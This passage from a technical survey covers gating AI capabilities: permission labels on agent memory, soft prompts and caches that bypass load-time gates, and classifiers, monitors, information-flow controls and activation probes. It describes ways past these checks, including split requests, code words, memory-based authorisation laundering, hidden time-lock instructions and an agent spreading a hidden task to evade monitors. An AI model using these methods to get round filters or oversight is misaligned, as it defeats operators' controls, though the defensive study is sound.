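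Checking permission at each read also lets an operator withdraw it quickly. In Liu's system, a change in permission takes effect at the next call to the model. In *ClawMMU*, revoking a source invalidates every note derived from it. An operator who turns off a module would also have to remove the conversation so far, because the model wrote its earlier answers with the module on.

Checking at intervals takes less work but leaves gaps. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, studied agents that keep their permissions in notes written by a model. In one case, a buyer had authority to order lunches from a caterer, and a later record that granted no authority listed the same caterer under reception refreshments. The model merged the two, and the agent then ordered refreshments that nobody had authorised.

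When models updated structured notes step by step, agents carried out an average of 27.7% of unauthorised requests across three domains. Rebuilding the notes from the full history after every three blocks of records reduced this to 4.3%. But timing mattered a great deal in a small test on purchasing, where the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Operators should therefore keep permissions in a trusted field that the model cannot edit, rather than rely on occasional checks to correct the notes.

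Both kinds of check depend on labels, so neither would detect a denied agent that built up the capability from unrestricted notes and its own practice. An operator could catch this by regularly testing the denied agent, with its current memory, on a fixed set of gated tasks and reviewing its permissions and notes whenever the score rises. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this.

Such a test would need to be fairly large, because on 100 tasks a real gain of 10 points could easily be mistaken for chance. The hosted model may also change between tests, as it seems to have done in the consulting pilot. The operator should therefore test the same model with an empty memory on the same day and track the difference between the two scores. The agent must not save notes from the test, or it will learn the test tasks. Even with these precautions, the test would detect an ability only after the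 agent had gained it and possibly used it.

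## Soft prompts, prefixes and cached attention states as loadable files

An agent's saved notes are text, so a host can read them before they enter the context. Soft prompts, prefixes and cached attention states contain only vectors. These vectors are trained or computed in advance, saved to disk and loaded when a request arrives, as an adapter would be. But the model attends to them as it would to a prompt, and its weights don't change. A load-time gate that checks only weights would let such a file through, even if it was made from the same training data as a module the gate blocks.

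### Training the input instead of the weights

Before a model processes a prompt, it looks up a vector for each token in a fixed table. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed extra vectors in front of the user's text and trained only those, leaving the model's weights frozen. These trained vectors are called a soft prompt. They can take any values, so they need not match the vector for any word.

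Soft prompts are very small. For T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt with five positions has 20,480 numbers. Lester and colleagues normally used 100 positions. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, soft prompts did as well as finetuning the whole model for T5-XXL, but worse for smaller models.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) trained vectors at every layer. A soft prompt supplies only the input to the first layer, and the model computes the rest. A prefix supplies the keys and values for its positions in all layers, so it is effectively a piece of KV cache that was trained rather than computed from text. In GPT-2 Medium, each position has a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each in all 24 layers, for a total of 2 × 24 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. On two of the paper's three main tasks, the prefixes had five positions, or about 250,000 numbers,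 compared with the model's 345 million parameters.

One of these tasks was to turn a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. The prefix scored 69.7 for overlap with reference sentences, full finetuning scored 68.2, and training ten vectors only at the input scored 62.2. Prefixes did slightly worse than finetuning at summarising news articles.

Li and Liang suggested giving each user of a service a separate prefix, trained only on that user's data. The service could then add or remove users by adding or deleting files, and process requests with different prefixes in a single batch. A load-time gate could manage these files as it would adapters.

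Every text prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, but the reverse is not true. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, give an example with LLaMA-7B. Starting from each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, the model produced 24,426 different completions. When they varied one trained vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively. An operator may therefore be unable to translate a vector file back into text.

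### What one prefix vector does to an attention layer

Let $t$ be the output of an attention head for the current token when there is no prefix. If the head gives a share $w$ of its attention to a single prefix vector $p$, the other tokens have to divide the remaining $1-w$. The new output is

$$t' = (1-w)\,t + w\,Vp$$

where $V$ is the matrix that turns $p$ into its value vector. With $t = (1,0)$, $Vp = (0,1)$ and $w = 0.25$, this gives

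$$t' = 0.75\,(1,0) + 0.25\,(0,1) = (0.75,\ 0.25)$$

Rearranging the formula gives $t' = t + w(Vp - t)$. The prefix adds a term to the attention output, much as a GRAM module adds a term to the MLP output, and removing the prefix removes the term. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024) similarly treats a prefix as a way to add new experts to a model, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) cites earlier work that regards prefixes as adapters.

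An MLP module can compute a different vector for each input, but $Vp$ stays the same whatever the user writes. Only $w$ changes from token to token. Petrov and colleagues derive a limit from this. A prefix cannot change the ratios between a head's attention to the other tokens, because the head divides each token's score by the total, and the prefix adds to the total without changing the other scores. If a head gives two words 60% and 40% of its attention, a prefix with $w = 0.25$ reduces these to 45% and 30%, and the ratio is still three to two.

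So a prefix cannot make the head prefer the second word to the first, but finetuning can, because it can change the matrices that produce the scores. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out skills a model already has, and combine some of them, but cannot teach a task that needs new patterns of attention. They also found that finetuning the same number of parameters could be enough to learn such a task, so the small size of a prefix is not the only reason it fails.

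The ratio stays fixed only if the layer's inputs stay the same. In a deep model, a prefix at the first layer changes the vectors that the second layer receives. This can change how the second layer divides its attention among the user's words, though the prefix's influence there is only indirect.

### Bringing out a skill or teaching one

Experiments broadly support the view that short prefixes depend on what the model has already learned. *Probing via Prompting* used prefixes to find out what linguistic information GPT-2 contains. Prefixes did as well as the other probing methods or better on the trained model, but barely beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer when GPT-2's weights were random.

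Lester and colleagues saw something similar with T5, which was originally trained to fill gaps in text and mark each one with a special token. Finetuning easily removes this behavior, but soft prompts often could not, and they worked well on only two of the five model sizes. On many tasks, the mid-sized models never gave a permitted answer and scored zero. After further training on ordinary text, soft prompts worked reliably at every size.

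*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) has a simpler example. A network learns to predict the flips of coins whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Someone then wants to use it for a game with only two coins, which might land heads 20% and 80% of the time. An ordinary prompt for this network is a series of earlier flips. After $h$ heads and $k$ tails, the probability that an ideal predictor assigns to each bias $\theta$ is proportional to

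$$\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{k}$$

This curve never has more than one peak, but the game requires two, at 0.2 and 0.8, so no series of flips can adapt the network perfectly. Soft prompts, which are not limited to heads and tails, improved the network's predictions but did not overcome this limit. Finetuning the weights was more flexible.

A short vector file is therefore a greater threat to a gate if the denied model still has much of the restricted knowledge, because the file may only need to bring that knowledge out. If only the withheld module has the knowledge, the file has to contain it, and the file's size limits how much it can hold. The five-position soft prompt, for example, is 40 KiB at two bytes per number. By comparison, the virology text used to train the 800M GRAM model was about 40 million tokens, or very roughly 160 MB.

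### What a long enough prefix could do

A few months later, the same three researchers published a proof that seems to contradict their first result. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) shows that a prefix on a single attention head can be enough to approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to sequence length.

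Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, explains that the two results are compatible, because the second does not need the prefix to change how a head divides its attention among the user's words. With $n$ prefix vectors, the formula becomes

$$t' = \Big(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\Big)\,t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,V p_i$$

Each $w_i$ depends on the token the model is processing. If different prefix vectors attract attention for different ranges of inputs, the head works like a lookup table, returning the stored value that best matches the input. With more entries, the table can approximate a function more closely.

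The table may have to be extremely long. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), the 2024 proof needs a prefix of length

$$O\big(\varepsilon^{-O(p^2)}\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $p$ here is the number of dimensions in the function's input. The notation hides constants, so it does not give exact lengths. But if the length were exactly $\varepsilon^{-p^2}$, an error of 0.1 would take 10 vectors for one dimension, 10,000 for two and a billion for three. The vectors inside a language model have thousands of dimensions.

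*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* proves a much smaller bound on prefix length, $O(\varepsilon^{-p/(2\beta)})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a smoother function. Ignoring constants again, ten dimensions with $\beta = 5$ would take only about ten vectors at the same error. Both formulas give sufficient lengths, so a shorter prefix might also work.

These proofs are weak evidence about whether a real prefix could replace a withheld module, because they show that suitable frozen weights exist, but ordinary training may not produce such weights. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) adds that the 2024 guarantee does not mean training would find the right prefix. Still, the first limit applies most strongly to short prefixes. A cached textbook gives each head tens of thousands of value vectors, so "a fixed direction" is no longer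 much of a constraint.

### Caches that stand in for documents

A cache made from ordinary text has one position for every token, which makes it large. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with eight key-value heads of 128 dimensions. If each number takes two bytes, the keys and values for one token take

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 131{,}072\ \text{bytes} = 128\ \text{KiB}$$

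The cache for 131,072 tokens is 16 GiB, about as large as the model's weights and roughly 30,000 times as large as the text. The table compares it with some smaller files, assuming two bytes per number throughout.

| File | Numbers stored | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt for T5-XXL, 100 positions | 409,600 | 0.8 MB |
| Prefix for GPT-2 Medium, about five positions | 250,000 | 0.5 MB |
| One module of the 800M GRAM model | 49.2 million | 98 MB |
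| Llama 3.1 8B cache, 131,072 tokens | 8.6 billion | 16 GiB |

*Cartridges*, which used the Kalamang grammar as one of its tests, trains a much shorter cache for each collection of documents. The model first generates practice conversations about the documents. Training then adjusts the cache, leaving the model's weights frozen, until the model predicts the same text from the cache alone as it would with the documents in its context. The model performed as well with the trained caches as with the full documents, while using 38.6 times less memory, and the server could process 26.4 times as much text per second. On the Kalamang benchmark, the method let a model with a 128,000-token window use 484,000 tokens of material. The researchers could also load separately trained caches together without retraining them.

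A cache like this is much more like a module than a pasted document. It has to be trained, works only with one model, and can be the size of a large adapter. A 16 GiB cache reduced by a factor of 38.6 would still be about 425 MiB. Its vectors can also carry the content of a whole body of text, which a short soft prompt cannot do.

*Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning* (Khatri, Kulkarni et al., 2025) describes MemCom, a system that trains a compressor once and can then apply it to new sets of worked examples, without training a new cache for every prompt. The compressor consists of two copies of the model. One reads the examples, and the other has a fixed number of memory positions that use attention at each layer to collect information from the first. The deployed model then attends to the collected vectors instead of the examples.

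They tested MemCom on five tasks of sorting short texts into categories. The table gives Mistral-7B's accuracy with about 6,000 tokens of examples, and with two different uses of an eighth of that space.

| Task | Categories | All examples | As many examples as fit in 768 tokens | All examples compressed into 768 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-Coarse | 6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| TREC-Fine | 47 | 82.7 | 68.6 | 79.8 |
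| HWU64 | 64 | 88.4 | 72.5 | 83.9 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 83.5 | 54.1 | 75.4 |
| Clinc150 | 151 | 87.1 | 69.8 | 82.4 |

Compression kept most of the benefit of the examples, and it helped most on tasks with many categories, where dropping examples hurt most. It was less reliable on the smaller Gemma2-2B. Accuracy on HWU64 fell from 77.7 to 36.2 at the same compression ratio, and at the mildest ratio, using fewer examples worked better than compressing them.

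In early tests, Khatri and colleagues also found that compression worsened translation from low-resource languages, where the model has to match individual words exactly. Compression might similarly worsen results for a laboratory protocol with precise names and quantities, so a compressed cache could be a poor substitute for the original document. Training the compressor also takes a lot of compute, with about 80 billion tokens in each of two phases, but the trained compressor needs little compute to process another prompt.

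Khatri and colleagues suggest compressing the examples into vectors in the cloud and running the model on a phone or similar device. The device would receive the vectors but not the text, so only the cloud service could check the examples.

Caches can also be split and recombined. In AdapShot, Ou and colleagues compute a separate cache for each worked example and store the caches in a pool. When a question arrives, the system picks the relevant ones and joins them in any order. A token's key depends partly on its position, so the system rotates the stored keys to match their new positions, without running the model on the examples again. The whole system was 4.64 times faster on average than DBSA, an earlier method for many-shot prompts.

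### Turning a document into an adapter

A document can also become a set of weights, as in AdapterSwap and the Kalamang experiment. Dherin and colleagues fitted a fixed matrix to a context, which suggests a way to do this without ordinary training. Another approach is to train a second network that reads a document and outputs an adapter's weights directly.

Some systems combine loaded context with changes to the weights. Khatri and colleagues describe LLoCO, a 2024 method that compresses long documents in advance but also needs LoRA updates to the deployed model. An operator with separate rules for context and weights would have to apply both.

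The same virology textbook could thus reach a model as text, as a cache computed from the text, as a trained cache or as an adapter. These forms differ in how well they preserve the book and how they affect the model. An adapter takes up no room in the context window, and if it changes the matrices that produce attention scores, it can affect the model in ways a prefix cannot. If permission depends on the type of file, a user who isn't allowed to load the textbook's adapter could load its cache instead. An operator can prevent this by attaching the permission to the source document and applying it to everything made from it.

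### Listing, signing and authorising vector files

A filter that reads text cannot inspect these files, since they contain no tokens. Lester and colleagues tried to interpret their soft prompts by finding the words whose vectors were closest to each trained vector. The nearest words often had related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the prompts as a whole made little sense. For prompts trained on yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which were about nature and science, the nearest words often included "science" and "technology". An inspector might therefore get a hint of a file's subject but could not read its contents.

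The loader, the software that puts a file into the model's memory, has an easier job. It handles a limited number of complete files, each made for a particular model. Before loading one, it can make three checks:

1. The file is on the operator's list, which records the model it fits, who made it and which data went into it.
2. The file carries a valid digital signature, so nobody has altered it since the operator approved it.
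3. The user has permission to use it.

A signature does not show that a file is harmless, so the operator has to test the file before signing it. One way is to measure how much the file raises the denied model's score on gated tasks. Files are easier to test than text prompts because a file stays the same between requests, while users can write a new prompt every time. But the test covers only that file, so if users can load several at once, the operator also has to consider combinations, and 100 files make 4,950 pairs.

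Huang and Singh's server already applies part of this procedure by rejecting caches made under a different permission. The server verifies the manifests (signed records that identify the model and checkpoint files) and looks up the user's permission before it checks a cache's labels. One of the eight attack types in their tests targeted this separation of caches by permission, and it never caused a private expert to run for a denied request.

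The rule also prevents an authorised request from reusing a denied request's cache. This repeats some computation but avoids the need to identify which vectors the private experts affected. Identifying them would be fairly simple in their Qwen model, because the experts are in the last two layers and each layer computes its keys and values before its experts run. For a given text, the experts can therefore alter only the last layer's part of the cache. A GRAM module, however, has a block in every layer, so it can affect the keys and values in all layers but the first.

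Trained caches need more detailed tags than this. Suppose an authorised employee generates the practice conversations using a model with its virology module on, then trains a cache on them for the same model with the module off. When a denied user loads the cache, no restricted weights run and the denied model's fingerprint matches, even though the content came from the module. The tag should therefore list the modules that were on while the model generated the training material, and the loader should require permission for all of them, as it would for an agent's notes.

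Reassembling caches makes signatures harder to use as well. When AdapShot moves an example to a new position, the example's attention keys change, and a signature on the stored file no longer matches them. The loader would have to verify each piece before moving it and make sure nothing else could alter it afterwards.

A host can avoid many of these problems by accepting only text from users and computing every cache itself. Petrov and colleagues mention calls for hosted services to let customers submit prefixes instead of prompts. A service that agreed would have to reject unsigned files or test each one, because attackers can optimise vectors to make a model misbehave in ways that no readable prompt would reveal. Users who run a downloaded model on their own machines control the loader and can turn off all these checks.

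## What a gate on context would have to catch

Permission checks on notes and signed files don't cover what a user types or pastes, so a gate on the context would have to cover that too. It would also have to catch text that teaches a model new abilities, even if the text is harmless, whereas most existing filters look for harmful text. Such a filter could block a threatening letter, which gives a model no new ability, and still allow a harmless microbiology textbook that might restore much of the virology ability a load-time gate withholds.

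### A test that depends on the model

Let $D_c(t)$ be the denied model's score on a gated task $t$ when its prompt contains the context $c$, and let $\tau$ be the highest score the operator is willing to accept. A perfect context gate would follow this rule for every session that lacks the module:

$$\text{block } c \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \max_{t \in T} D_c(t) > \tau$$

where $T$ is the set of gated tasks. The rule makes no mention of harm, intent or subject.

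Suppose the operator sets $\tau$ at 50, and the denied model scores 30 unaided, 41 with one half of a textbook chapter, 43 with the other half and 58 with both. The gate should admit either half but not both together, so checking files one at a time isn't enough. After an upgrade, the new denied model might score 52 with only one half, and the gate would have to start blocking a file that it had correctly admitted for a year.

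Whether the gate should catch a document also depends on which other modules are on. A model with a cell-biology module needs less explanation of virology than a model without one. In GRAM, 15 of the 16 configurations withhold at least one capability, so a single document could need up to 15 separate decisions.

An operator could apply the rule literally by running the denied model on the gated tasks with each new context in its prompt. With 100 tasks and three runs of each, every request would need 300 extra runs. That is far too much compute for live prompts, though it might be feasible for skill packages or signed caches. For everything else, the operator needs a check that approximates the rule with less compute.

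### The hard cases

Some contexts would pass almost any check that looks at one piece of text at a time. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who wants a program that secretly records what someone types. In three separate conversations, the user asks for an email inviting the reader to download an attachment, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that emails a file. Each of these has innocent uses, and the user puts them together. Worked examples in a prompt can combine in the same way, except that the model puts them together.

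Ordinary textbooks are even harder to catch, because nothing in them is suspicious, even to a reviewer who sees everything, and thousands of students upload them too. A virology course, a laboratory manual and a statistics primer might together be enough to raise a model's performance on a gated task above the limit.

A procedure may also contain no keyword that gives it away. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attackers who had a model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, and others who split a question across the functions of a program and asked the model to reassemble it.

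Material can arrive over many sessions, through an agent's memory or from a patient user. A check that starts afresh each session covers only a small part of it.

Finally, the model may reach the gated conclusion by reasoning from facts that nobody would restrict, so a gate that inspects only incoming text has nothing to block. Shumailov and colleagues point out that in this case it is hard to trace the model's behaviour to any one thing the user supplied, and unclear who should be held responsible for it.

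### Classifiers that read the exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents filters for Anthropic's Claude models, with one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. On 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

Cunningham and colleagues found two ways past this design. A question broken into scattered pieces got past the prompt classifier, and an answer in agreed code words got past the answer classifier, whose input did not include the agreement. These tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer. The size of the drop varied a lot, so better disguises may reduce it.

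Their remedy is an exchange classifier. It reads the prompt, then reads the prompt and answer together as the model generates the answer. To save money, they later added a cheaper check that sends only suspicious exchanges to this classifier. In the final version, that check monitors the model's internal activations.

They paid people to attack each version with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

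| System | Compute (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Activation monitor, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The compute savings are large and easy to believe, but the improvement in robustness rests on very few events. The final system had one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. If the final system were no better, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none would occur roughly 12% of the time. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a method that worked on all eight questions. Experts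 outside the paid programme did find such methods for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

These classifiers learned to recognise exchanges about weapons. An exchange classifier should catch many procedures written without keywords, because it can compare the code words with their definitions. It could also catch a derived conclusion once the model starts to write it down. But its training gives it no basis for blocking a textbook that teaches the model without discussing weapons.

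### Monitors that follow a task over many steps

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on pieces that are harmless individually. The researchers took 582 harmful tasks that others had split into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests, and had a language model simulate an agent's work on each task. They did the same for 583 benign tasks. Language models acting as monitors then rated how suspicious each step was from 1 to 10.

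The monitors did well when judged on whole transcripts. The best had an AUC of 0.96, meaning a randomly chosen harmful transcript received a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one 96% of the time. Pramod and colleagues also assessed the timing of alarms, counting an alarm as well timed only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts a message to steal passwords at step 14, commits to sending it at step 25 and mails the stolen data out at step 68. An alarm at step 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and an alarm at step 71 would come too late to prevent the theft.

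| What the monitor did | Harmful transcripts flagged at any point | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the current step only | 78% | 33% |
| Read everything so far and judged the overall intent | 96% | 17% |
| Read everything so far and judged the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Pulled out suspicious quotations and judged those | 93% | 50% |

The timing figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the alarm threshold on the same transcripts they scored. Choosing it on separate transcripts lowered the figures by about 12 points on average.

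Most badly timed flags came early. An early flag can be correct for a context gate, which has to act before the model has read enough to do the task. But the monitors were often reacting to how a conversation sounded. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of the transcripts in which it refused at the first harmful step.

A monitor built for one threat can also fail on another. The monitor that judged overall intent had an AUC of 0.96 on split-up tasks, but only 0.52, about the same as guessing, when the harmful instruction arrived inside a tool's output. So developers should not assume that a good misuse monitor would also detect a context that teaches a gated skill.

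All of these figures allow false alarms on up to 10% of benign transcripts, which is too many for most services. Pramod and colleagues also warn that their results don't cover an adversary who deliberately tries to avoid the monitor. Each of their transcripts contains the whole task. For tasks spread over time, they cite Hills and colleagues (2026), who had an agent distribute a hidden task over several batches of code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed it, while one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

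### Rules about origin and permission

An operator can gate a text by where it came from and who may use it, without judging its content. Computer scientists call this information-flow control. As with the permission labels on an agent's notes, the data carries a label that passes to anything derived from it, and the software checks that label before allowing an action.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent built on this principle. One kind of label lists the people who may read a document, and another records whether data is trusted. Suppose someone sends the user an email containing a hidden instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. The email is untrusted, so once its text has entered the planning model's context, FIDES blocks that model from sending messages outside the company, without needing to recognise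 the instruction as an attack.

Applied strictly, this rule would make an agent useless after it read a single web page. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text out of the planning model's context. It saves the text under a name such as "email 1", which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the plan depends on what the text says, a separate model without tools reads it and answers in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so it can hardly convey a hidden instruction.

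CaMeL, another 2025 system, makes a similar division. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes one model that turns the user's request into a Python program fixing the sequence of actions, and a quarantined model that processes the untrusted data but cannot change the program. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the software running the program also tracks where data came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

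Costa and colleagues found that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether outside text can hijack an agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of them. With the same policy enforcement on both agents, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than a simpler agent when using GPT-4o, and 16% more when using the reasoning model o1. With the policies off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

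These systems protect an honest user from other people's text. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's own messages are trusted, whereas a context gate has to deal with a user who supplies the forbidden material on purpose. An operator who wanted to use the same machinery would have to change it in a few ways:

- Give text from users a label of its own instead of treating it as trusted.
- Check labels before every call to a model. FIDES normally checks before tool calls, because its designers treat a model's reading and answering as harmless, but they note that the check can come earlier.
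- Apply the rule to the quarantined model too. If a model without the virology module reads a virology manual in quarantine and passes its answer to the user, the manual has done its work.

With these changes, origin rules would work well for anything from the operator's own library. They could keep a restricted manual out of a denied session regardless of its wording, even if it described a procedure without technical terms. They could also handle material spread over several sessions, if labels stay attached to an agent's notes. For textbooks that are sufficient only in combination, the operator could count how many passages on a subject each user has retrieved and block further retrieval at a limit.

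But a label records where a text came from, and a pasted paragraph has no reliable origin. If the operator allows pasted text, a user can paste in the restricted manual, and if the operator refuses all of it, the service becomes much less useful. Origin rules also do not cover conclusions the model derives from unrestricted facts.

### Monitors on internal activations

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the vectors that its layers produce for each token. At token $t$ it computes

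$$p_t = \sigma\big(w^{\top} a_t + b\big)$$

where $a_t$ holds the model's activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to produce the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 8 billion to run a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

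A probe trained on Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. Around 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the production system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier.

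A probe has an advantage against disguised text because it reads the guarded model's activations rather than the text itself. If the model has inferred that "food flavouring" means a reagent, its activations may reflect the reagent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites Youstra and colleagues (2025), who found probes a stronger defence than language-model monitors against ciphers in particular. But Wybitul objects that there is no guarantee the model uses the concept a probe has learned to detect.

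There are two obstacles to using a probe as a context gate. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and those are the requests a virology gate would see most. They also cut their test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the results don't cover a prompt that contains a whole book.

The way Cunningham and colleagues train their probe would probably also make it miss in-context teaching. If two conversations begin with the same harmless passage and one later turns harmful, a simple training rule would train the probe to rate that passage as 50% likely to be harmful. Their method avoids this by giving most weight to the tokens that the probe rates most likely to be harmful, so it can still rate the opening as harmless. That is right for detecting weapons questions, but a textbook used for in-context teaching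 is this kind of harmless opening, so the probe would probably flag, at best, only the answer.

A probe trained with the virology module on may not work with it off, because switching the module off changes the activations. An operator would have to test a probe on every module configuration and repeat the tests after each model update.

None of these experiments used a model with a module denied, so the next table is a judgement based on how each mechanism works.

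| Hard case | Classifier or monitor on text | Origin and permission rules | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples harmless one by one | Often, within one conversation | Only if the examples carry labels | Perhaps, once the answer takes shape |
| Textbooks that suffice together | Only by blocking students too | Yes for the operator's library, no for pasted copies | Only by blocking students too |
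| Procedures without keywords | Often, if it reads prompt and answer together | Yes for labelled files | Often |
| Material spread over sessions | Only with a stored record | Yes, if labels persist | Only with a stored record |
| Conclusions the model derives | Once the model writes them down | No | Perhaps while the model is reasoning |

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 contain a context that would lift a denied model above the limit. The classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The share of flags that are correct is

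$$\frac{0.95 \times 100}{0.95 \times 100 + 0.001 \times 9{,}999{,}900} \approx \frac{95}{95 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.94\%$$

So fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, and five dangerous requests still get through. Reviewing every flag for five minutes each would take about 840 hours. With the 10% false-alarm rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed, there would be a million false flags.

A cascade reduces the number of false flags. If a second check on the flagged requests kept 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones, about 90 correct and 100 false flags would remain, so nearly half would be correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, classifiers tend to flag the same requests, which is why Cunningham and colleagues gained more from combining a classifier with a probe than from combining two classifiers.

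The operator could also count each user's flags. This would expose an attacker who needs many requests, but false alarms also concentrate on certain users, such as a graduate student in virology who might set off the filter every day. Knowing who she is, as under output-level access control, would do more to clear her than interpreting her text more accurately.

### Why judging pieces of text has limits

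Some limits would remain however good the classifiers became. Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. No filter can therefore block all the programs that behave like malware and no others. They concede that this does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and text length.

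They then prove that, even for texts of limited length, a consistent filter on answers must permit everything or forbid everything. The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that if a text is forbidden, so is every encoded version that the user can decode. Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. Some code turns a set of forbidden texts into an equally large set of permitted ones. The filter cannot detect whether the user will decode one of those permitted texts into something forbidden, so by the second assumption it must forbid that text as well.

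An extreme version needs only two permitted answers, say "yes" and "no". The user asks the model to write the forbidden text as ones and zeros without showing it, then asks in separate conversations whether each digit is a one. A text of 1,000 characters at eight bits each takes 8,000 questions.

Real models make mistakes when they encode long texts, and a filter on the prompt might detect the strange instructions. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover filters that read prompts and answers together, as exchange classifiers do. They don't consider methods that read internal activations.

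Mosaic attacks, like the one that produced the keystroke recorder, are a more practical worry. They work against any filter that checks one conversation at a time, even if it classifies every piece correctly. The user needs to know how the pieces fit together, but this is less of an obstacle with a context gate, because the user can put all the pieces into one prompt and have the model assemble them.

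### Why a weak filter can miss what a strong model reads

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter much faster than the model cannot always recognise dangerous prompts. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which encrypts a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation.

The puzzle they use is to square a number $r$ over and over, $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$:

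$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = p \times q$$

Take $p = 5$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. Someone who knows only that $n = 55$ has to square ten times modulo 55: 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16. Someone who knows $p$ and $q$ can replace the exponent $2^{10} = 1024$ by its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1) = 40$. That remainder is 24, and $2^{24}$ is also 16 modulo 55. With $t$ at a million, the solver would need a million squarings, while the sender's exponent would stay below 40. Real puzzles use enormous primes, so that nobody can work out $p$ and $q$ from $n$.

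The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with the puzzle's answer as the key. The encrypted message looks like random digits, and the attacker uses those digits in place of random numbers when generating an innocent-looking prompt. A model that knows the method can recover the digits from the wording, solve the puzzle to decrypt the instruction, and follow it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

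Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for answers. For any model, there is another model whose answers are harmful by some measure, but no efficient filter can tell them from the original model's answers, even if the filter runs longer than the model itself.

Both proofs show that such models can exist. The researchers deliberately build a model that decodes hidden instructions, and they acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. They also assume that the operator does not trust the model and that the filter has no access to its internals. An operator that trained its own model is in a better position on both counts. The capability gap that Wybitul describes between a model and a small classifier is still a real, milder version of the problem.

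### What remains possible

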